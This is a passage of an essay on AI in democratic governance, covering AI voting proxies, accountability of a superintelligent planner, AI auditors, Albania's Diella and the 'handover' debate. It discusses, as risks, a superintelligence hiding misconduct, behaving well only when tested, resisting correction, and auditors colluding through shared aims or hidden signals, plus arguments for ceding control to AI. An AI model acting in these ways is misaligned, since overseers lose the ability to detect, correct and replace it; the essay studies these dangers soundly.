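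The town could give everyone the same model, but then the same mistakes would affect everyone's votes. If residents chose different models, the mistakes would be less alike, but some people, probably including the data centre company's managers, would have better proxies than others.

Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, which would remove some of these advantages. The town could also let the proxies vote but not negotiate, so their skill at argument wouldn't matter. But then they couldn't trade approval of the data centre for soundproofing and a limit on water use. A reasonable compromise would be to let proxies negotiate proposals and have people vote on the results.

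### Review, withdrawal and spot checks

Defenders of proxies can answer many of these objections by proposing that owners have the right to see, change and withdraw whatever a proxy does for them. Habermolt gave its users those rights, but fewer than one in ten used them to revise an opinion. How the town treats an owner's silence therefore matters a great deal.

If a proxy's vote counts unless its owner objects, nearly everyone will take part, but many won't know what they have voted for. Requiring owners to confirm each vote may make turnout as low as it was in Madrid or among Vanguard's investors. The town could require confirmation for a data centre but not for the colour of the park benches. The nurse could also give her proxy standing instructions, such as never to agree to more noise at night without asking her. She would need enough time to withdraw a vote before the result became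 binding, because withdrawing it later could undo a bargain that other residents were relying on.

Spot checks would catch mistakes that owners miss. Before each important vote, the town could ask 200 randomly chosen residents to vote for themselves before seeing what their proxies had decided. Suppose the proxies were misreading a tenth of the data centre's supporters. The town would find about ten supporters whose proxies had voted against it, and no opponents whose proxies had voted for it. Chance would very rarely produce such a lopsided result, so the town would know to hold an ordinary vote. If the proxies were instead 85% accurate and made independent errors, there would be more mismatches, about 30, but roughly equal numbers in each direction. The check wouldn't reveal whether the proxies had been changing their owners' minds for months.

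Privacy is harder to protect. With a secret ballot, nobody can check how the nurse voted, but her proxy holds a detailed record of her politics, and an employer or a relative could press her to show it. Lavi replies that banks and armies manage to protect their secrets, and that people may need less political anonymity once power is widely shared, but neither point would help someone whose husband demands to see her phone.

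### Proxies and the six functions

| Function | Likely effect of AI proxies |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Strong if residents choose their proxies and set limits, weak if everyone gets one by default |
| Responsiveness | Views count between elections, but shared errors can reverse close results |
| Accountability | Residents can correct their own proxies, but nobody has to answer for the combined decision |
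| Political equality | Better for people who can't attend, worse for people with weaker proxies or whom models misread |
| Deliberation | Proxies exchange reasons, but most of their owners don't |
| Peaceful replacement | Easy for one person's proxy, harder for whoever runs the whole system |

Accountability is the weakest point. If the proxies approve the data centre and the noise is unbearable, the nurse can dismiss her proxy, but it may have voted against the project. Thousands of her neighbours could dismiss theirs without removing anyone responsible for the decision. Keeping an elected council would solve much of this. The proxies could advise it, and councillors who rejected their advice would have to explain why and later face the voters.

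Replacing whoever runs the system would be difficult if one company or government office held everyone's data. Lavi considers power the most serious problem with her own proposal, because leaders would have to set up the system and then give up their power to it. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that there is some chance people will use the model if someone develops it and none if nobody does. Her argument leaves out the possibility that leaders would build the system and keep control of it. Hidalgo's design offers more protection because people would choose where to store their data and many providers would run the system, as with email. The town could then replace a provider it no longer trusted without making 30,000 residents train new proxies.

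## Can people hold a superintelligent decision-maker to account?

Suppose the town replaces its planning staff and council vote with an AI system. The system approves the data centre after predicting that night-time noise at the nearest houses will stay below 40 decibels, but the prediction is wrong. If a council had made this mistake, residents would know which councillors to vote out.

To hold the system to account, residents need information, such as noise readings from someone independent of the system. They also need to be able to judge its explanations, such as a claim that a faulty fan caused the noise and that nobody could have foreseen it. They need a sanction that makes the system behave better or stops it from deciding. Finally, they need an available replacement. If the old planning staff left ten years ago and nobody else understands the town's water and power supply, switching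 the system off could hurt residents more than the noise does.

Elected governments often lack one of these. For example, Brazilian voters could always remove a corrupt mayor, but they did so more often when auditors told them about the corruption before the election. A superintelligence could supply more information than anyone could read, so the ability to judge would probably be the scarcest of the four.

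### Punishment or selection

The political scientist James Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, argues that voters see elections mainly as a way to choose good types, meaning politicians who are competent, principled and want what the voters want. Most people assume instead that elections control politicians through fear of defeat. But people tend to dislike politicians who would do anything to be re-elected, and many support term limits. Both attitudes would be odd if voters relied on fear, because a politician desperate for re-election is the easiest to frighten and a term limit removes the fear of defeat in the final term.

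Voters who think about the future also find it hard to punish officials for misconduct. Suppose the mayor has taken a bribe but the only challenger is incompetent. Residents may sensibly keep the mayor, and a mayor who expects this has less reason to refuse bribes.

Selection can still improve behaviour, since a dishonest politician may act honestly to pass for an honest one. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model voters who watch officeholders' performance and decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always work hard, while others are opportunists who may not. Good long-run results are always possible in the model. When conditions favour incentives, opportunists may keep working hard, although they may also slack. Otherwise, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and good results come mainly from selecting politicians who always work hard.

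### When misconduct pays

An invented example shows how much punishment depends on detection. Suppose holding office is worth 100 to a politician, an act of misconduct would gain her 20, and voters remove her if they find out. She compares the gain with her expected loss:

Expected loss = chance of detection × value of office

If the chance of detection is 30%, she expects to lose 30, so misconduct would leave her worse off. If it is 5%, she expects to lose only 5, so she would come out ahead. The break-even point is 20%.

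A superintelligent ruler could probably hide misconduct much better than a politician can. A harsher penalty could make up for poor detection, but at a 5% chance of detection it would have to exceed four times the value of office. Courts can add fines or prison to a politician's loss of office, but these would do little to deter an AI system that has no money of its own and no life outside its work.

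The system may not value office at all, in which case its expected loss is zero even when detection is certain. Designing it to value office highly would give it a strong incentive to hide evidence. If office were worth 1,000 to it, a 5% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of 50, which is enough to deter it. But hiding the evidence would then be worth up to 50, which is more than it would gain from the misconduct.

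The town could instead punish someone who does care about being punished, such as the company that built the system. A large fine would give the company a reason to test its product properly. Fines work only while the company can control the system, so control over the system itself has to come from selection, training and correction.

Selecting a trustworthy system also depends on detecting misconduct. Suppose half the systems on offer are trustworthy and the other half commit some misconduct every year. If residents have a 30% chance of detecting misconduct each year, a system with five clean years has about an 86% chance of being trustworthy. If they have only a 5% chance of detecting it, that figure is about 56%, barely above the initial 50%. Residents also couldn't tell a good system from a bad one that behaved perfectly until nobody could remove it.

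People can train, test and correct a superintelligent system in ways that voters never could with politicians. Developers can try to shape its aims before it takes office and change them afterwards. Inspectors can give a thousand copies of it the same planning application, changing only the applicant's name, to see whether it favours anyone. But a system that recognises tests might behave well only during them, and changing its aims helps only if the people changing them can tell good aims from bad ones.

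### Rost's six requirements

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent authority could meet the standards that people apply to unelected public bodies. He assumes favourable conditions, in which the authority has a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and at least tries to do it. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals.

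Rost sets six requirements and first applies each one to an existing institution. One is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in people's lives at will, even if they never use it. Another is subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the lowest level of government that can handle them. A third is corrigibility, which means accepting correction, including shutdown.

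| Requirement | Existing case | Problem with a superintelligent authority | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in American criminal sentencing | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Citizens can't effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Its powers keep growing | Limits that independent reviewers enforce |
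| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Several systems that check each other |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't evaluate its work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist correction | Technical progress, though this is uncertain |

Rost calls the first four structural failures, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. He thinks better institutions could remedy the problems with subsidiarity and resilience. For legitimacy and non-domination, he thinks theorists would first have to work out what it means to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons, or for those people to contest a power far more capable than they are.

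The Roman case shows why he worries about correction. In 458 BC Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to handle a military crisis. Cincinnatus resolved it and resigned after sixteen days, although the law allowed him six months. Other Romans could have punished him for staying in power. A superintelligence would have to accept correction that it could avoid. It might do so because its aims were right, because engineers had found constraints that no intelligence could escape, or because it had reasoned that keeping people's trust helped it govern. Nobody has shown how to guarantee any of these.

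Its powers could also grow without any misconduct. Legislatures might give it more to do because it seems to be doing well, or it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and people might approve afterwards. In the town, the planning system might take over the roads because the data centre's lorries use them, and the school budget because new workers bring children.

Rost's most useful point is that these failures could all happen at once with a superintelligence, because explanations, questions and dismissal would all depend on whether the overseers could evaluate its work. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, and the government can eventually appoint another. This difference makes it odd to class accountability with the merely technical problems, and Rost accepts that the label may understate how deep the problem goes.

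Failing any one of the six requirements counts as failing overall. This is a strict test, since Rost concedes that existing bodies don't fully meet all six. He also considers the objection that taking his requirements from democratic theory rigs the result, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the framework does distinguish between better and worse arrangements. That is a fair answer for human institutions. But if citizens must be able to follow a ruler's reasons, a ruler that by definition reasons in ways they can't follow fails that requirement regardless of how it governs.

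### Judges, central bankers and surgeons

All this assumes what Rost calls cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern must have roughly similar minds. That premise needs testing, because people already obey, or trust their lives to, experts whose work they can't follow.

Few citizens could follow a long judgment on planning law, but the losing side's lawyers can, and so can the judges who hear an appeal. Citizens rely on a chain of people who are independent of the judge and understand the subject about as well as the judge does. Rost would say that a citizen could follow the judgment too, with enough effort, because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. But citizens seldom make that effort, and the appeal protects them even when they don't.

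Central banks also show how people can judge experts by results. The Bank of England has an inflation target of 2%, and its governor must write a public letter to the government whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. It was harder to tell how much of this was the Bank's fault, because energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. It took another central banker to explain part of the failure. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US central bank, to review its forecasting, and he found serious weaknesses, including outdated software.

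Medicine relies even more on results. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients slept and woke up. But someone has to interpret the results. In the early 1990s, too many babies were dying after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Parents had no way of knowing this, but Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, noticed it and collected the figures. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have been expected in a typical unit.

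Patients can also refuse an operation or find another surgeon, but a resident who distrusts the planning system still has to live with its decisions.

These cases suggest that Rost's premise is too strong. People can hold experts to account without matching their expertise if someone independent does match it, or if everyone agrees beforehand on a measurable result. The second condition could hold for a superintelligence with a narrow job, such as keeping the town's water clean. It is much less likely to hold for the data centre, since residents disagree about what a good result would be. Rost adds that a superintelligence could predict how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. And no human expert could do what Bolsin did if the misconduct were too subtle for any human to notice.

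### AI auditors

Another AI system might be able to notice it. The town could hire AI auditors to examine the planning system's decisions and report to residents or a court.

Auditors don't always have to be as intelligent as the system they check. Simple programs could check Alpöge's enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the rules of logic are exact. A town could write some exact rules too, such as never approving a site that takes more than a set amount of water from the river. A fairly basic auditor could enforce that rule against a superintelligence, provided the auditor had its own water meters.

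For less exact questions, a good auditor would point to something that people can check for themselves. For example, it might report that the planning system used rainfall figures from an unusually wet decade, which residents could check against rainfall records. If it reported only that the approval was unsound, residents would have conflicting conclusions from two AI systems and no way to choose between them.

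Better methods for looking inside AI systems would help auditors, but Rost notes that current methods extract individual features from large models and do not explain the models' decisions.

Using several auditors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose the town hires five, and each catches 20% of the planning system's misconduct. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches a given act is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. In the earlier example, that would be more than enough to deter a ruler who valued office.

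Now suppose the auditors all learned from similar data, so they all miss the same half of the kinds of misconduct, and each catches 40% of the rest. Each still catches 20% overall, so they do just as well as before when tested separately. Together, the five catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or about 46%, and adding more auditors cannot raise this above 50%. If the planning system learned which kinds they missed and kept to those, they would catch nothing.

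Auditors can also notice misconduct and keep quiet. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting for it. AI auditors might keep quiet about the planning system's misconduct without being paid, if they shared an aim with it, such as avoiding human interference. Copies of the same model might be able to collude without communicating, since each could predict what the others would do.

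The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collusion like this is less likely among many different systems, because one that refuses can expose the rest. The town could make refusal more likely by using auditors from rival developers, limiting contact between the auditors, and rewarding findings that people can confirm. These precautions are sensible with ordinary AI, but less reliable if every available superintelligence came from similar training or if the auditors could exchange signals that no human would recognise.

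### Algocracy and the duty to explain

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher describes a danger that doesn't require any misconduct. Algocracy is rule by algorithms, in arrangements that limit how far people can take part in decisions or understand them. Danaher sets aside the familiar worry about governments secretly collecting data. He is concerned about systems that people couldn't follow even if nobody hid anything, and argues that relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. (Whether good enough results could make up for this is a separate question.)

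Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping such systems out of public decisions, but they would lose benefits that might include fewer deaths or less poverty. Or they could accommodate the systems, for example by having humans review the output or using technology to improve human understanding. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value. Human review is especially weak against a superintelligence, because a reviewer who can't follow its reasoning can only approve the decision or reject it without a good reason.

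Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who hold power must explain how they use it. Reasonably competent members of a community have to be able to tell whether someone is exercising power over them by proper procedures and with proper authority. Those in power owe this explanation to the whole community as well as to the person a decision affects. If the council can't explain how its AI system rejects planning applications, on Lazar's account it shouldn't use the system to reject them, even if most of the rejections are correct.

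The duty to explain a decision may be easier to meet than it sounds, because people need to know who authorised the system, which rules it applied and what evidence it used, but don't need to follow every step. A superintelligence could explain this more clearly than any planning officer, and could answer people's questions at any hour.

An AI system's explanation may be clear without being the real reason for its decision. Residents can partly test this by checking whether the explanation predicts decisions in similar cases. If the system says it rejected a workshop because the noise would exceed 40 decibels, it should approve a similar workshop that stays within that limit and reject one that exceeds it, whoever owns them. If it keeps failing this test, it is giving reasons it doesn't act on. The test works best for common decisions, because a rare one, such as whether to allow a data centre,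 may have no similar case to compare it with.

Making the system govern by rules that people can test might also make its decisions worse. Rost thinks a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow. That seems too pessimistic, because a plan to cool the data centre with waste water, for example, might be very hard to think of but easy to understand afterwards. For decisions like this, the town could require an explanation and lose little. Where no explanation is possible, people could still use the system's advice to decide what to investigate, without being bound by it.

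### Diella in law and in practice

Albania has already had to decide who answers for an AI minister. The minister, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it responsibility for public procurement and said public tenders would become entirely free from corruption, the Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

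Diella, Albania's "AI minister", is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Prime Minister Edi Rama answers for the system instead.

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with Diella. The court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that using AI cannot change who is responsible for them. The full decision, published in November, found that the provisions created no new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's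 *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court's reasoning about responsibility should make it hard for any official to avoid blame by saying that Diella made the decision.

There is no public evidence that Diella has made any decisions. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and in August IntelliNews still described its work on tenders as a future plan of Rama's. In September 2026, Rama told the United Nations that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026). But a month after Diella's appointment, DW had found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it.

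If Diella began choosing winning bids, Rama would have to answer for many decisions he hadn't made. This is a reasonable rule, because the risk of losing office would give him a reason to get the decisions checked. But voters judge a prime minister on everything at once, and few would change their vote over one road contract. A company that lost a bid unfairly would need a court or review body that could see how Diella had scored the bids and order a new decision.

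Albanians would also have to watch the agency that runs Diella. Shehu reports that in December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against some of its senior officials. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. The accusations are about the officials' own conduct, and nobody has shown that they tampered with Diella. But anyone at the agency who could change Diella's instructions or data could decide who won a contract without bribing a minister.

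## If an AI governed better than elected politicians, would its rule be legitimate?

Suppose Diella did everything Albania's prime minister promised and every public contract went to the best bid. Albanians would be better off, but that wouldn't settle whether Diella had the right to decide anything else. In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about the same issue on a much larger scale.

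### The dispute over handover

A handover is the deliberate transfer of lasting political control from humans to AI systems. Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in the AI industry, defended the idea in October in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems might serve them best if those systems were in control.

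AI systems would have the final say under both a handover and a succession, so the two could begin with identical laws and differ only in the systems' aims. Supporters of handover therefore need to be right about alignment, whereas a town can usually survive misjudging one councillor.

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of AI safety people who work outside the AI companies support some form of handover to AI, and that support is higher among those with key jobs at the companies. This is a rough impression, since she had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks and was relying on conversations.

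### Government as a service

Alexander's argument has three steps:

- The state is a service provider.
- People may automate a service when machines do it better.
- So people may automate government when machines govern better.

The first step describes most of what a state does. Britain has 650 MPs and about six million public employees, nearly all of them unelected. Someone renewing a passport wants it to arrive on time and doesn't much care who or what printed it.

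But a service normally has a customer who decides what to order. If the night nurse hires a plumber, she chooses the tap. With the data centre, the town has to work out what to order. Its 30,000 customers want different things but will all get the same result, and those who dislike it will still have to pay for it.

The second step is plausible largely because customers keep this choice. People trust automatic lifts without understanding them, but they still choose the floor. Alexander's premises therefore support automating the planning office much better than automating the council. To justify automating the council, he also needs the premise that machines could choose a town's aims better. An aligned AI might do this by working out what residents would want if they had thought it through, but then the argument depends on whether people are entitled to do that thinking themselves.

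The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more careful version, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate over someone if obeying it helps her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. The nurse has every reason not to poison her patients, so she should follow the hospital's dosage rules even when her instinct differs. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. A superintelligence could pass his main test on almost every subject, so the disagreement would be about whether running a town falls under this exception.

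### From Kemalist AI to God

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first refers to Kemalism, the doctrine of Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and later returned power to civilians. A Kemalist AI would let politicians govern most of the time, but they would have to guess what might provoke it, as Turkish politicians did between coups. It could therefore influence their decisions without intervening.

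A president would be one system holding power, and a parliament would be several sharing it. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Such a state would leave people more freedom than most governments do now, but the town would still need a way to decide about the data centre.

In the last version, people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, who quotes this, thinks Alexander favours it. The instruction sets no time limit and gives nobody a way to object, so people would have to rely entirely on their earlier check that the AI was aligned.

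### Teslo, Ball and Mowshowitz

Teslo doubts that anyone could carry out that check. She also can't see when most of humanity would have consented to a handover, or what democracy would mean after one. Many of the people she met seemed resigned rather than enthusiastic. One, who builds AI at a large company, told her that he would prefer an outcome other than permanent rule by AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

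Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objects to this resigned view. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments, which people hold because they think this outcome is inevitable rather than good. He argued that people who believed this five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment. The lower unemployment is fair evidence that institutions adapt more slowly than technologists expect, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might do the jobs that today's systems still leave to people. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism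 might have to be abandoned. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a published version of the lecture, he notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. This would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The only other plan Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover is not to build superintelligence.

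If he is right, handing government to an AI may be the least bad option once superintelligence exists. But a few companies would have created that situation by building superintelligence. If a town accepts an AI government because it has no alternative, it has not authorised the companies that left it without one.

### Amodei's denial

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were pushing back. It linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI completing a task, such as driving a car, is different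 from one governing society. Axios stood by its story.

Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts the company fully approved. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes the slide as envisioning a "utopia ruled by God in a box".

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover to AI, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. According to Parekh, one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Critics most often cite a passage from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it he suggests, with a lot of hedging, that AI systems might one day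 distribute resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares this to parents who provide for their children and decide when to reward or punish them.

The passage describes one possible economy, so it is weak evidence that Amodei wants AI to make laws. But it does show that his distinction between tasks and government is hard to maintain. Paying people is a task, but a system that decides what everyone gets paid for has more influence over their lives than most legislatures do.

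On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had reason to welcome the contrast with its competitor Anthropic. But if companies kept to such limits, they would address Mowshowitz's worry more directly than by promising that humans will stay in charge of something far cleverer than they are.

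### Judging rulers by results

Some philosophers would accept AI rule if it produced better results than the alternatives. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, because it is power over other people. He thinks people should have it only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best results, and that democracy is justified only if it does better than the alternatives. His argument does not require the ruler to be human.

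Arneson judges a government by its results, which include more than wealth and health. It would count against AI rule if it made people passive or left them unable to recover from a mistake. His view also gives an AI the right to rule only while it remains the best option, and the AI might keep its power after losing that right. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a working way to remove the AI.

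Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, is a related idea. Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant can reasonably object if the jurors ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can likewise object when ignorant or biased voters decide important questions for them. One of his proposals resembles what an AI proxy would do. Everyone would vote and take a short test of political knowledge, and statisticians would estimate how the same public would have voted if well informed.

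Brennan's principle gives only limited support to AI rule, because it rules out incompetent rulers without requiring the most competent ones. By this standard, a jury that weighs the evidence carefully is good enough, even if a retired judge would have done better. Likewise, if an elected council handles the data centre competently, the principle doesn't justify replacing it with a superintelligence that would handle it brilliantly.

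A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a bolder argument in Forethought's newsletter in June 2026. He would hand control to AI systems that reflect on philosophical questions, because he thinks they are more likely to get the important moral questions right and less likely to make horrific moral mistakes. Elected legislatures have made such mistakes. In 1850, the US Congress passed a law that forced people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery. But voters and later legislatures could undo that law, and Congress repealed it in 1864 after years of agitation by people whom most respectable opinion had considered wrong. If people handed over their moral judgement to an AI, they would need it to be right, or to be willing to listen to those who said it was wrong.

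### Guardians and colonies

In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl uses the term "guardianship" for rule by a wise minority and treats it as democracy's most serious rival. He thinks guardians would need three things: knowledge of what is good, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and enough virtue to pursue it. A superintelligence would easily have the technical knowledge, and successful alignment would give it something like the virtue.

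Knowledge of what is good is more doubtful, and Dahl points out that most technical decisions depend on it. An expert in nuclear weapons can calculate how likely a strategy is to prevent a war, but her knowledge of physics doesn't help her decide how many lives it is acceptable to risk. Dahl also distinguishes delegating a decision from giving up control of it. A patient can let a surgeon operate on her without giving the surgeon the right to choose all her future operations.

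Both points apply to an AI guardian, though superintelligence might weaken the one about moral knowledge. If moral questions have answers, an AI system might find them, but people would still need some way to tell that it had.

The record of human guardians is also bad. Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a perfect despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity", would leave his subjects with stunted minds, because people who have no say in public affairs stop thinking about them. Yet he spent 35 years working for the East India Company and defended despotism over people he considered not yet ready for self-government. The company was sure that it governed Indians better than they could govern themselves. Colonial rulers generally had interests of their own, which an aligned AI might not have. But they also chose how to judge their own government's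 success, and the makers of an AI government could easily choose how to judge theirs.

### What makes the expert the boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this gives those people the right to rule. Anyone who claims that right has to answer his question, "what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks that people may impose laws only if every reasonable person could accept the justification for them, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who the political experts are.

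With AI, they might disagree less. Suppose the town's system had predicted water use to within 1% for twenty years, while human planners were regularly wrong by 20%. It would be silly to deny its expertise on water, but residents couldn't use that record to assess its judgement of how much quiet nights are worth.

Estlund also worries about ranking citizens. Educated voters might share biases that nobody has noticed, so giving them more power could harm everyone else. An AI ruler that disregarded everybody's votes would not rank one citizen above another, so this worry would apply mainly to the town's choice of system. If three companies each offer a superintelligence and the systems reach different decisions about the data centre, choosing one means preferring its makers' idea of good government to the others'.

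### Equality when nobody votes

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality. People disagree about justice, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience, so anyone without a say lives under rules that reflect other people's biases. He thinks society must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, and that an equal vote does this.

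Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people can reasonably object to being anyone's inferior, and that having more power than others over the laws makes someone their superior. In a democracy, he argues, everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the laws, so people can obey them without being anyone's inferior.

AI rule would satisfy a simple version of both demands, because everyone would equally have no political power. For Kolodny this may nearly be enough, since his complaint is about relations between people, and the nurse and the company director would be equally powerless under an AI ruler. Christiano's argument holds up better as an objection. Residents would still live under judgements that weren't theirs, and their equal lack of power would do nothing to correct any bias in the system, which would probably have come from its designers or its training data.

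Real arrangements would seldom be so equal. If five engineers could change the system's instructions, they would stand above the other residents in just the way Kolodny objects to. Even if they locked the system permanently, the people who had written its aims would have more power over the laws than anyone born afterwards. Some humans would therefore rank above others under AI rule unless everyone had an equal part in setting it up.

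### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's theory of domination fits this case most closely. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he probably tries to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree. In his view, people are free when they can look others in the eye without fear or deference.

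Pettit counts companies and states, as well as people, as agents that can dominate. Storms can ruin people's lives without dominating them, because storms have no will. An AI government that made plans and gave orders would resemble a state much more than a storm. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, applies similar reasoning, that "benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship," to the companies that control the leading AI models.

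Supporters of handover can reply that an aligned AI could not interfere at will, because its aims would prevent it. Pettit would not accept this defence of a human master, since a master's good character is still his own and could change. But alignment might be more stable than character, and people would have designed it. A system that reliably followed residents' stated wishes would even be under their control, perhaps more than any council has been. But a system that followed what it thought they would want after proper reflection could overrule any resident by deciding that she hadn't reflected enough.

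Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) makes a different criticism, which applies to Pettit's whole theory. Simpson argues that any large enough group of people could gang up on anyone else, so if the mere possibility of interference is domination, everyone is always dominated. Defenders of AI rule could use the same argument to claim that only the likelihood of interference matters. I think a defender of Pettit might answer that it also matters whether anyone could resist.

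A group that gangs up on someone has to recruit its members and keep them from leaving, while an AI system that ran its own police would need nobody's help.

### Could a people vote for it?

Most of these objections would be weaker if people had chosen AI rule. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of choosing to submit to a ruler. He thought people could agree to obey a sovereign for the sake of peace, and that they couldn't withdraw their consent while the sovereign could still protect them.

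John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people give a legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". On this view, a parliament that voted to hand its power to an AI would be giving away power that the people had only delegated to it. The people themselves could set up a new form of government, and Locke let them choose a monarchy. But he denied that they could give anyone absolute and arbitrary power, because nobody has such power over their own life. His argument therefore allows an AI president with legal limits, but not an AI asked to arrange the world as it sees fit.

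Mill reached a similar conclusion about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). Society normally respects people's choices because it values their freedom, but someone who sells himself into slavery gives up every later choice. Mill thought that freedom could not include being "free not to be free". A national vote for a permanent handover is harder to defend than selling oneself, because if 55% of voters chose it, they would also give up the freedom of the other 45%.

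Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 shows that a time limit on power may achieve little. It let Hitler's government make laws without parliament and was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party. Parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Terror around the 1933 vote had already deprived the act of authority, but even after a free vote, Germans would have had to rely on the government to give the power back.

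Germany's postwar constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the principle that state authority comes from the people, so a two-thirds majority would not be enough to hand power to an AI. But the constitution also allows the German people to replace it freely with a new one, and the ban on such amendments doesn't settle what a new constitution may allow.

### Transfers that people can take back

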